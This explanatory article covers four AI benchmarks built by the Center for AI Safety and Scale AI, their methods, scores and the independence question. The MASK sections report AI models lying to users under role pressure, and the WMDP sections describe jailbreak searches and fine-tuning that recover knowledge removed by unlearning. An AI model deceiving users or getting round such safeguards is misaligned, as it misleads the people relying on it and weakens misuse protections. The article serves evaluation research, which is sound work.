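# The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI: their joint benchmarks and the dispute over independence, 2024 to 2025

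## The two organizations and how they divided the work

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence. Scale AI is a company in the same city that sells data and testing services to firms that develop AI models. Between March 2024 and October 2025, they jointly released four public tests of AI systems: WMDP, on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon; Humanity's Last Exam, on expert academic questions; MASK, on lying; and the Remote Labor Index, on paid freelance work. The partnership raised a question about independence, because a nonprofit that warns of AI's dangers was working with a supplier to AI developers.

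### The Center for AI Safety

Dan Hendrycks founded CAIS after finishing a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. The center had more than a dozen employees when Time profiled him in 2023. It does safety research, brings new researchers into the field and argues for safety standards. In May 2023 it issued a public statement that said reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 500 academics and industry leaders signed it.

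Hendrycks was making tests for AI systems before CAIS existed. In 2020 he and six colleagues published Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects that became a standard measure of language models. Scale AI's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) credits MMLU to CAIS. This attribution is loose, since Hendrycks was still a doctoral student in 2021, but four of the seven authors later published under the center's name. By early 2024 Hendrycks and his colleagues had also built MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games for measuring deception and power-seeking by an AI player, and HarmBench, which compares ways of attacking models to make them misbehave.

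### Scale AI and its evaluation lab

Scale AI built its business on data labeling, in which paid workers write, sort or grade the examples that developers use to train and test models. A worker might mark the better of two answers to a medical question, for example. With many thousands of such marks, a developer can train a model to give the preferred kind of answer. Intel Capital's *Scale AI Raises $1 Billion Series F*, a repost of Scale's funding announcement, lists OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft as customers, and Meta and Amazon among the new investors.

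In 2023 Scale AI set up a research group, the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL), to build evaluation products and to research evaluation and "red teaming", which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Its first head was Summer Yue, who had led research at Google DeepMind on training the chatbot Bard from human feedback.

In the conference talk *Trustworthy human evaluations for Large Language Models*, Yue argued that developers find careful in-house evaluations burdensome and that models have overfitted the public test sets. Scale offered to run these evaluations for them. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* describes Scale's first public rankings, which compared 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI on coding, Spanish, following instructions and fifth-grade mathematics. Several of these developers were also buying data from Scale.

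### How such tests work

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. On MMLU, for example, the score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Guessing gives about 25% on a test with four options per question, such as WMDP, so only the part of a score above 25% is meaningful.

Language models once scored no better than chance on MMLU, but *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models score above 90%. A test is saturated when scores are so close to the top that it no longer distinguishes the models. If two models score 91% and 92%, a few ambiguous questions or wrong entries in the answer key could account for the difference. The paper, which is the *Nature* version of Humanity's Last Exam, gives the saturation of older tests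 as the reason for building a new one.

Publishing a test also means that its questions can end up in the training data for later models. A model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Test makers therefore keep some questions or tasks unpublished, in a private set. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) released 1,000 examples with *The MASK Benchmark* and held back 500. If a model did much better on the public examples than on the hidden ones, that would be reason to suspect it had been trained on the public ones.

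A short program can grade multiple-choice answers. For short written answers, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other models. Humanity's Last Exam uses OpenAI's o3-mini to decide whether each response matches the correct answer. The judge can accept 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2, but it is instructed not to solve the problem itself.

Judging a floor plan or an advertisement is difficult. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's update on the Remote Labor Index, describes an LLM judge that the center tuned to agree with human graders on earlier models. For GPT-5.5, a newer model, the judge passed 17.9% of the projects, while the human graders passed 6.25%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, but the center concluded that it needed human graders.

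### Why the two could use each other

Tests of this kind are expensive because people write them, check them and sometimes grade them. WMDP cost over $200,000 to develop, according to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). That is at least $48 for each of its 4,157 questions. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question.

Scale sponsored a $500,000 prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that the leading models of the time could not answer correctly. About 13,000 attempts succeeded, and those questions went to human reviewers, who all had graduate degrees in their fields.

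The Remote Labor Index requires new human grading for every model tested, in addition to the work of building the benchmark. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Three people independently compare each AI deliverable with the professional's, taking an average of 11.4 minutes per comparison. For the 230 projects in the private set, this comes to more than 130 hours of grading per model, not counting time spent training the graders. A nonprofit with a small staff would struggle to sustain this grading alone, whereas Scale's ordinary business is recruiting, training and checking large numbers of paid workers.

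What Scale got in return is less well documented, but its own announcements suggest some benefits. When Scale agreed to develop testing methods with the government's US AI Safety Institute, it cited WMDP and Humanity's Last Exam as part of SEAL's record. The agreement let developers have Scale test their models and, if they chose, share the results with the government. A company that sells tests to AI developers needs others to trust them, and publishing with academics and a safety nonprofit presumably helps. It may also help with hiring. In its job advertisement *SEAL Research Scientist, Frontier Risk Evaluations*, Scale promises support for outside collaboration and for publishing research.

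### Who did what

Of the four papers, only the *Nature* paper has a formal statement of contributions. For the other three, the evidence of how the work was divided is mostly the order and affiliations of the authors, along with remarks on method and the two organizations' web pages.

| Test | Released | Subject | Size | Recorded for CAIS | Recorded for Scale AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | March 2024 | Hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry | 4,157 public questions | One of two first authors; Hendrycks as joint adviser; convened the experts with Scale | Two of three second authors; Alexandr Wang as joint adviser |
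| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Expert academic knowledge | 2,500 public questions and a private set | Joint design, platform, funding and review; three of four project leads | Joint design, platform, funding and review; one of four project leads; sponsored the prizes |
| MASK | March 2025 | Lying under pressure | 1,000 public and 500 private examples | Three of four lead authors | One of four lead authors |
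| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Paid freelance projects | 10 public and 230 private projects | Three of six lead authors; one of five senior authors | Three of six lead authors; four of five senior authors; software for computer use; manual grading |

Of the four benchmarks, WMDP was the least exclusive to the two organizations. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's summary for general readers, describes a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and industry partners that the center convened "in collaboration with ScaleAI". WMDP's authors included researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The other first author, Alexander Pan, was at Berkeley.

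On Humanity's Last Exam the partners were closer to equals, at least formally. Phan and colleagues state that both organizations designed the dataset, ran the platform that collected the questions and paid for the work. The author list has ten names under CAIS and 74 under Scale, but the contacts for questions, Long Phan and Hendrycks, are both at CAIS. This fits a small research team drawing on a much larger staff, although a count of names is a poor measure of work.

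MASK describes in more detail what such a staff does. Ren and colleagues found that prompts written by a language model were poor and repetitive, so they had people write them instead. Employees trained the writers in groups and made them pass a quiz. New writers could complete only three tasks before a reviewer looked at their work, and the best writers became reviewers. Separate auditors then checked a random 10% of the tasks to keep the error rate below 5%. The paper calls the trainers only "full-time employees", but data-labeling companies work this way, and Scale probably supplied much of this process.

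Scale also built part of the testing software for the Remote Labor Index. To carry out a long project, an AI model needs a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Mazeika and colleagues used Scale's scaffold for models that can operate a computer through its screen, and an existing one, OpenHands, for the rest. According to the Center for AI Safety, Scale also manages the people who grade the work manually, and the headline score of this jointly owned test depends on their grades.

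### Staff, Meta and the partnership in 2026

People moved between the two organizations while the tests were under way. The clearest case is Nathaniel Li, a first author of WMDP and one of the four leads of Humanity's Last Exam. On a personal web page, Li describes working early on as a researcher and technical writer at CAIS, then moving to Scale to work on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and thanks both Hendrycks and Yue as supervisors. The *Nature* paper still lists Li under CAIS, so its count of three project leads from the center and one from Scale understates the overlap between the two.

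On June 12, 2025, Scale confirmed that Wang, its co-founder and chief executive, was leaving for Meta, and that Meta was making a large investment in the company. SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang departs to join Meta* (2025) cites Reuters for the terms, $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Estrada (2026), in *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel*, gives the same figures and adds that the stake carries no votes. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion. Meta was already a customer and an investor, but the deal increased its holding and took Scale's co-founder to a developer whose models Scale tests.

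As of December 2026, Wang was both Meta's chief AI officer and the chair of Scale's board. Jason Droege, previously Scale's chief strategy officer, ran the company as interim chief executive for a little over a year. Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, took over on August 10, 2026, as Scale AI (2026) had announced in July. By then Scale was also selling AI applications to companies and governments, and The Next Web's *Scale AI hired a cloud salesman as CEO* reports that this business was on course to overtake the data business within 18 months.

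*Meta Befriends Scale AI* reports that Meta hired members of Wang's team along with him. The Remote Labor Index, published four months later, lists ten authors, including Wang, Yue and Julian Michael, as having done the work "while at Scale AI". The Singapore Conference on AI's *Julian Michael* (2025) had listed Michael as head of SEAL that April. The note in the author list does not give the ten authors' new employers, so it does not show how many of them went to Meta. Turnover at CAIS was lighter, with three authors marked as having worked on the project "while at CAIS".

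Scale continued its evaluation work, opening a new public ranking, SEAL Showdown, in September 2025. On March 9, 2026, it introduced Scale Labs, a broader research group "building on the work of SEAL". Bing Liu, a senior author on the Remote Labor Index who had stayed at Scale, announced the group.

The partnership with CAIS survived all this and was still operating in 2026, though the clearest sign of it is the upkeep of an existing test, the Remote Labor Index. The center's undated update on the index uses the name Scale Labs and says the index was released less than a year earlier, which places the update between March and October 2026. In it, the center calls Scale Labs "our partners" and links to a leaderboard at each organization. It directs developers who want a model graded to write to Udari Sehwag, one of the paper's six lead authors, at a Scale address.

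## Testing for dangerous knowledge and for lying

WMDP and MASK both use indirect measures. WMDP tests knowledge related to weapons instructions, because researchers could not publish the instructions themselves as exam questions. MASK compares what a language model states under pressure with what it states without pressure, because researchers could not observe whether the model intends to deceive. How much either score means depends on how closely these measures track knowledge of how to make weapons and intent to deceive.

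### Questions next to the hazard

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The test uses a proxy because measuring dangerous knowledge directly would be unwise. Li and colleagues sort the knowledge in each field by how hazardous it is, from general science to instructions that someone could follow in an attack. The questions come from between these extremes and cover prerequisites for the dangerous knowledge, topics that border on it, and single components of it. The assumption is that a model ignorant of this middle ground will also be ignorant of the more hazardous knowledge.

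A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. A model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help much with a weapon, but one that does well may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps, which the test does not measure. Li and colleagues suggest using WMDP as a screen, with models above some threshold going on to a fuller examination, for instance by biosecurity experts.

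The researchers first outlined how an attacker might proceed in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, then wrote questions about what that attacker would need to know at each stage. More than half of the questions concern cybersecurity, mostly finding flaws in software, because that is often the hardest part of an attack. Testers count whichever of the four answer options a model rates as most probable as its answer, so a model that would refuse to discuss the subject in conversation still gets a score.

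The researchers acknowledge that a public test of this kind could itself serve as a guide for misuse, so they dropped every question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two further specialists screened each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers then reviewed the whole set against US export controls on arms and dual-use technology. This screening was in addition to the ordinary quality checks and presumably accounts for part of the $200,000 cost.

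The review also produced the best evidence that the public questions work as a proxy for more sensitive knowledge. Reviewers had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues used these as a private test. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. After the researchers removed much of its biology knowledge, using a method described below, its scores on both sets fell together.

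This is encouraging, but the check covers only one model and one field, and with 122 questions a score near 60% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The same team wrote both sets of questions in the same format. The result shows that knowledge of the publishable material goes along with knowledge of the sensitive material, but not whether either kind would help someone in a real laboratory. The authors add that many of the biology questions draw on open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may recognize an answer without understanding it.

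### Two versions of the test

Accounts of WMDP give different numbers of questions. In the launch announcement of March 2024, Li and colleagues presented 4,157 questions and a method called CUT for removing hazardous knowledge. They later reduced the set to 3,668 questions and replaced CUT with a simpler method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The abstract on Scale's website gives the later number and method. A more recent revision of the paper has the old figures in its abstract, but its breakdown by topic lists 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, which add up to 3,668.

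### Removing the knowledge

Developers usually guard against misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around a refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat it. Unlearning is meant to solve this by removing the dangerous knowledge from the model, so that even a successful jailbreak would extract nothing useful.

RMU works on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent a piece of text as it passes through the model's layers. Training adjusts the model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. In RMU the loss has two parts:

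L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The researchers feed the model hazardous text, such as the scientific papers behind the biology questions. L_forget is the average squared distance between the model's activations on that text and a fixed target, c·u, where u is a random direction and c sets how far along it the target lies. Making L_forget small pushes the activations for all hazardous text toward the same meaningless point, so the later layers can do little with them. L_retain is the average squared distance between the changed model's activations and the original model's on ordinary text from Wikipedia. Making it small keeps the model as it was on everything else.

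The weight α sets the balance between the two parts of the loss. For Zephyr-7B it is 1,200, so a given disturbance on ordinary text adds 1,200 times as much to the loss as the same distance from the target on hazardous text. The method computes the loss at a single early layer and changes only that layer and the two before it.

CUT had the same structure but a more elaborate target. It pushed activations in a direction meant to make the model resemble a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues found that a random direction did equally well, because CUT worked by making the activations much larger than normal.

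At the launch, Li and colleagues reported that CUT reduced scores on WMDP to the level of guessing and barely changed scores on MMLU, the general exam. RMU came close to this on the revised questions. It lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, while the MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. Li and colleagues also tried three older methods on the same model. The one that lowered the biology score most brought it down only to 43.8%, and it lowered the MMLU score by seven points.

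The MMLU average conceals some damage, however. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's introductory virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. Computer security fell from 65.0% to 45.0%, while college biology lost only about five points, so the harm was concentrated in the subjects closest to the target. "The WMDP Benchmark" attributes this to the ordinary text used in unlearning, since general encyclopedia articles don't show the method where harmless virology ends. In an experiment on unlearning MMLU's law questions, the model's score on jurisprudence, which was meant to be preserved, also dropped, from 71.3% to 37.0%.

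Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, especially in cybersecurity, so Li and colleagues propose that developers give the public the unlearned model and keep the original for approved users such as virologists and security professionals. They did not apply unlearning to chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss.

The researchers also tested whether RMU, the unlearning method, had removed the knowledge. An automated attack that searches for a jailbreaking string broke the original version of a larger model, Yi-34B, in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned version still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps and seven hours of computing, though the experiment used just one question from each of two fields. The method failed a harder test, fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen material. Training an unlearned model on text about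 cyberattacks restored its cybersecurity score. The researchers concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. They regard fine-tuning as outside the problem they set out to solve, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply unlearning last, but anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Distinguishable Deletion* that methods for deleting knowledge from a model often leave some of it behind, and that attacks can recover knowledge that the model has only learned to withhold.

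WMDP is now mostly useful for testing unlearning methods, as in that paper, where Yang and her co-workers use it as one of three benchmarks for a new method. The age of the questions matters little for this purpose. WMDP is less useful for measuring how dangerous the newest models are, because GPT-4 already scored 82.2% on the biology questions in 2024, which left little room to tell stronger models apart. For biology, the safety ranking on the Center for AI Safety's own AI Dashboard instead uses part of the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The ranking measures how useful a model is at answering dual-use questions, including whether it will answer at all, which WMDP leaves out by design.

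### What MASK counts as a lie

Developers often cite tests of truthfulness as evidence that a model is honest. Ren and colleagues argue that most such tests measure accuracy, meaning whether the model's belief matches the facts. They define honesty as whether the model's statement matches its belief. Someone who sincerely gives the wrong date for a battle is honest but inaccurate. A model can score higher on an accuracy test by knowing more, without becoming less willing to deceive.

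"The MASK Benchmark" takes its definition of lying from philosophy. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends the listener to accept as true. It is debatable whether a language model believes anything, so the paper uses a working definition of belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward another.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the test concerns whether the Great Barrier Reef has suffered mass coral bleaching since 2015, which it has. The pressure prompt makes the model a spokesperson for a tour company worried about cancellations, and a customer asks whether the reef has bleached in recent years. The model says it has not. In separate conversations that don't involve the tour company, the testers ask the model about bleaching three times in neutral terms and add two indirect questions to check that its answers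 are consistent. Each time, the model answers that the reef has bleached.

An LLM judge then reads the responses and reduces each one to a position on the proposition, here "has not" under pressure and "has" otherwise. An ordinary program compares the two positions and records a lie because they differ. The benchmark divides the work this way because a judge proved unreliable at deciding directly whether two responses conflicted. If the spokesperson had merely praised the scenery, the judge would have found no clear position and the program would have recorded an evasion. If the neutral answers had contradicted one another, the model would have counted as having no belief, so its response under pressure could not have counted as a lie. The true state of the reef affects only the accuracy score, so an error in the answer key cannot cause an honest model to be recorded as lying.

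The 1,500 examples fall into six categories. Some resemble the tour company example. In others, the model has private information and a reason to hide it from the user, or has already made a false statement and must either repeat or correct it. The rest call for made-up statistics, the continuation of a draft that contains falsehoods, or outright disinformation.

The researchers checked the automated procedure against 150 examples they labeled by hand, and the two agreed in 86.4% of cases. Small differences between models mean little when the labels disagreed in roughly one case in seven. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025), which used a different judge, also warns that results may depend on which judge the testers choose and how they instruct it.

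### How the score works

The honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies. A model that gives 40 honest answers, 30 evasions and 30 lies in 100 examples scores 70%, and one that evades every question scores 100%. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Ren and colleagues defended this scoring by arguing that a fully evasive model makes no false statements. They accepted that the test also counts lies of omission as evasions, even though omissions can mislead people just as well.

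The rule visibly changes the results. Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models. The table shows six of them, with honesty scores calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Honest answers | Lies | Evasion or no belief | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7% | 33.4% | 38.9% | 66.6% | 80.1% |
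| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 23.0% |

Among the ten leading models that the paper features, lying rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, a gap too wide to be explained by the judge's errors. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher honesty score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gave fewer honest answers. The highest honesty score went to Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model with very little knowledge and so few beliefs to contradict.

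Papers do not all report the same number for honesty on MASK. Góral and colleagues give the honesty of Llama 3.1 8B as 20.8 before their intervention. This is close to the 18.8% of honest answers that the MASK paper reports for that model, and far from the 76.5% that MASK's scoring rule would give. Readers who compare MASK results across papers need to check which figure each paper uses.

### Are larger models less honest?

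The paper's best-known finding is that models trained with more computing tended to score higher on accuracy but lower on honesty. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models using a rank correlation, which is 100% when two measures put the models in the same order and −100% when the orders are opposite. The correlation with the amount of computing used in training was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty.

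The link between size and dishonesty calls for caution because small models, such as Llama 3.2 1B, have fewer beliefs, and a model without a belief cannot lie about it. The MASK Benchmark repeated the analysis without the examples on which a model had no belief, and the link became weaker but did not disappear. It also used a stricter measure, which ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. That measure, again leaving out missing beliefs, showed no correlation. These results are good evidence that making models larger had not made them more honest, but much weaker evidence that it makes them less honest.

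A single run makes a model look more honest than it is. Over ten runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42.1% of the examples, and GPT-4o on 63.0%.

### Lying or following orders

One could object that a model told to write something misleading is only following instructions. The definition requires intent to deceive, which MASK does not test for separately. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they build the intent into the scenarios. They did filter out prompts that explicitly tell the model to lie or fabricate.

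The strength of the objection depends on who is deceived. In the reef example, the customer asks a sincere question and gets a false answer. A human spokesperson who gave that answer on the company's orders would still have lied to the customer. When a user instead asks for a leaflet containing a claim that both the user and the model treat as false, the model resembles a ghostwriter, who may share the blame for deceiving readers but has not lied to the client. MASK counts both as lies. No single kind of example accounts for a disproportionate share of these lies, so the finding would probably hold without the ghostwriting cases, though the percentages might change.

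The MASK paper offers two pieces of evidence that the benchmark measures more than obedience. One comes from a follow-up test in which researchers told GPT-4o, after it had responded to the pressure prompts, to drop its role and say whether its previous answer had been true. Excluding evasive replies, its answers agreed with MASK's labels 83.6% of the time. This shows that the model could identify the statement as false, which rules out simple ignorance. But an actor could also identify a false line after a play, so the result does not establish intent to deceive.

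In the other experiment, models chose between hypothetical outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for the honest outcomes tended to lie less on MASK, with a correlation of −51.9% on the less favorable way of counting. This pattern would have no obvious explanation if MASK measured only how well a model follows instructions.

Anthropic avoids the question in its own work on detecting lies, which borrows scenarios from MASK. Its researchers consider it a fault if a model states one thing when asked neutrally, states the opposite under pressure and then stands by it, whether the right word is "lying" or "inconsistency". This is probably the safest way to read MASK's scores, which measure how often a model playing a role contradicts what it otherwise maintains. A company that offers a model to customers has reason to care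 about such contradictions whatever they are called, and Scale Labs' *MASK* page mentions the legal liability that a lying system could create for its owner.

### Improving the score, and later results

Simple remedies make models somewhat more honest. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama 2 7B by 12.2 points and that of the 13B version by 8.8. Training the models to bring their activations closer to those they show when told to be honest raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. Góral and colleagues, one of whom works at the Center for AI Safety, adjusted activations while the model was running, without retraining it. They adjusted many layers, with the strongest changes in the middle of the network. Llama 3.1 8B's share of honest answers rose from 20.8% to 38.0%, and six of the seven models tested did better with this method than with no adjustment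 or a single-layer one. The method requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

Scale AI runs a public MASK leaderboard on a private split of the data, but few developers seem to have adopted the test themselves. The blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* notes that only a few of the leading models released since March 2025 came with MASK results, and announces a replication to test whether honesty still fails to improve with scale. The original finding rests on models from early 2025 and before, which are several generations old by late 2026.

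## Testing for expert knowledge and for paid work

Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index measure performance more directly than WMDP and MASK. On the exam, a model has to give the right answer, and on the index it has to deliver work that a client would accept. The disputes are mostly about how many of the exam's official answers are wrong and whether finishing a freelance project amounts to automating a job.

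### Collecting questions that models could not answer

On September 16, 2024, CAIS and Scale AI publicly asked experts for questions too hard for the best AI models. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, and anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

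The questions are often very specialized. One is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another is which syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 are closed, according to recent research on a medieval pronunciation of Hebrew. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short exact answer.

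Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two other versions of o1 if the question had no image. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed. Expert reviewers scored these, suggested improvements and narrowed them to about 6,000 candidates. The organizers and a group of trained reviewers then chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

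The reviewers mainly checked whether a question was suitable, not whether its answer was correct. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, first version) states that reviewers did not have to verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes.

### Why the first scores were so low

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. The organizers had already removed the questions that the panel could answer, so the panel's scores were bound to be close to zero. They were above zero mainly because a model can fail a question on one run and get it right on the next. GPT-4o's score therefore doesn't measure the share of all expert questions it could answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the later version in *Nature*, says the low scores are "partially by design" and warns against reading small changes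 near zero as progress.

The filter only partly explains the low scores, because the questions were hard for that whole generation of models. Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which were not on the panel, scored only 3.0% and 6.6%. The best early result, 13.4% on the questions without images, came from o3-mini, which was also outside the panel.

The models were also overconfident. The researchers had each model state its confidence in its answers and compared this with how often it was right. GPT-4o's calibration error, a measure of the typical gap between the two, was 89 percentage points, so it must usually have stated about 90% confidence in answers that were nearly all wrong. GPT-5, released after the exam, scored 25.3% and had a calibration error of 50 points.

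Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. By November 2026 the leading models were well above that. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.2% for that model, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rise from GPT-5's 25.3% somewhat overstates how much the models themselves improved, because the later models used tools, usually web search and code execution. The public questions had also been online for almost two years, long enough to enter training data. A comparison with scores on the private set would show how much this mattered.

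In 2025, "Humanity's Last Exam" presented its benchmark as the final broad academic test of its kind. The version in *Nature* drops this claim and uses the initials HLE in place of the full name. Both versions argue that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research. "Expert level" here refers to a large group of specialists, since nobody is an expert in more than a hundred subjects. The average score can also hide large differences between fields. On the text-only questions, o3-mini scored 18.6% in mathematics and 5.2% in the humanities.

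### How many of the official answers are wrong?

In 2025 four researchers at FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the exam. They concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

The organizers' selection method makes a high error rate plausible. If the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the question correctly appears to fail, and the question passes the filter. The filter let through about 19 of every 100 attempts. If contributors had the wrong answer in 3 of every 100, nearly all of those mistakes would be among the 19. About 16% of the questions reaching the human reviewers would then have wrong answers, and the reviewers were not expected to spend long checking them.

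The exam's organizers arrived at lower figures than FutureHouse. They had students from leading American universities solve a sample of questions in full. The organizers, the auditors and the question's author then went back and forth over any apparent error until they all agreed. After one round, the organizers removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused trouble. A second round gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. The *Nature* version says each sample had 200 questions, while the earlier version says 300, so the estimate has a margin of error of four or five percentage points.

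For a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, they found about 18% disagreement when several experts reviewed each question. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which they consider close to FutureHouse's method and result. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to count disagreement. They argue that one reviewer is not enough, because in several cases a single reviewer settled the answer by knowing a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

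Their other two arguments are weaker, because their own rules required unambiguous answers that experts in the field would accept. They explain that some answers come from a contributor's own experiments and are hard to confirm in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. An answer that outside experts can't confirm may be true, but it is a poor basis for marking a model wrong.

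These errors lower the highest score a model can earn through knowledge alone. If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 85%. In chemistry and biology, the limit would be about 82% on the authors' stricter count and 70% on FutureHouse's. These limits are approximate, since experts can dispute an answer that is right. A model that scored 95% would be matching many answers that experts reject, most likely because it had seen them before. Claude Fable 5.2, at 74.2%, is probably about ten points below the overall limit, so the exam can still separate the leading models, but not for much longer.

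The authors responded with HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they planned to update regularly with corrections and new questions. They intended researchers to switch to it when models reach the limit of the original. However, scores can only be compared within the same edition.

### Buying finished work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do work that people have paid for. Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They excluded categories that required physical labor, such as local photography, or that were hard to assess on their grading website, such as back-end programming. They advertised for freelancers in the remaining 43 categories who were willing to sell past work, and collected 550 projects. To cover rarer kinds of work, they also commissioned a few projects and got permission to use others they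 found online.

After several rounds of checking, 240 projects in 23 categories remained. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. In another, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

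The scores apparently cover all 240 projects, including the ten public ones, because the percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240, although the researchers say they used the 230 private projects for scoring. Manus, the best AI agent at the launch in October 2025, completed six projects (2.5%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest, completed two. A gap of four projects is too small to establish a ranking, so the researchers also had graders compare the agents' work with one another, which shows progress even on projects that no agent completes.

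### What counts as a pass

Three graders each give the AI's work one of three ratings: a reasonable client would reject it, it is as good as the professional's, or it is better. The majority decides the final rating. The automation rate is the share of projects rated as good as the professional's or better. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

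Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because when nearly all the work is bad, graders can agree by rejecting nearly everything. Two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers rechecked all the work that graders had passed, which protects against wrongly passed work but not against wrongly rejected work. They also expected agreement to fall as AI work improved, so grading is probably harder now than at the launch.

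Many of the early failures were obvious, though. Almost 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. Manus's six successful projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, which is about half its automation rate.

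### From 6 projects to 99

| Published | Best model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Mazeika and colleagues |
| By mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Center for AI Safety |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

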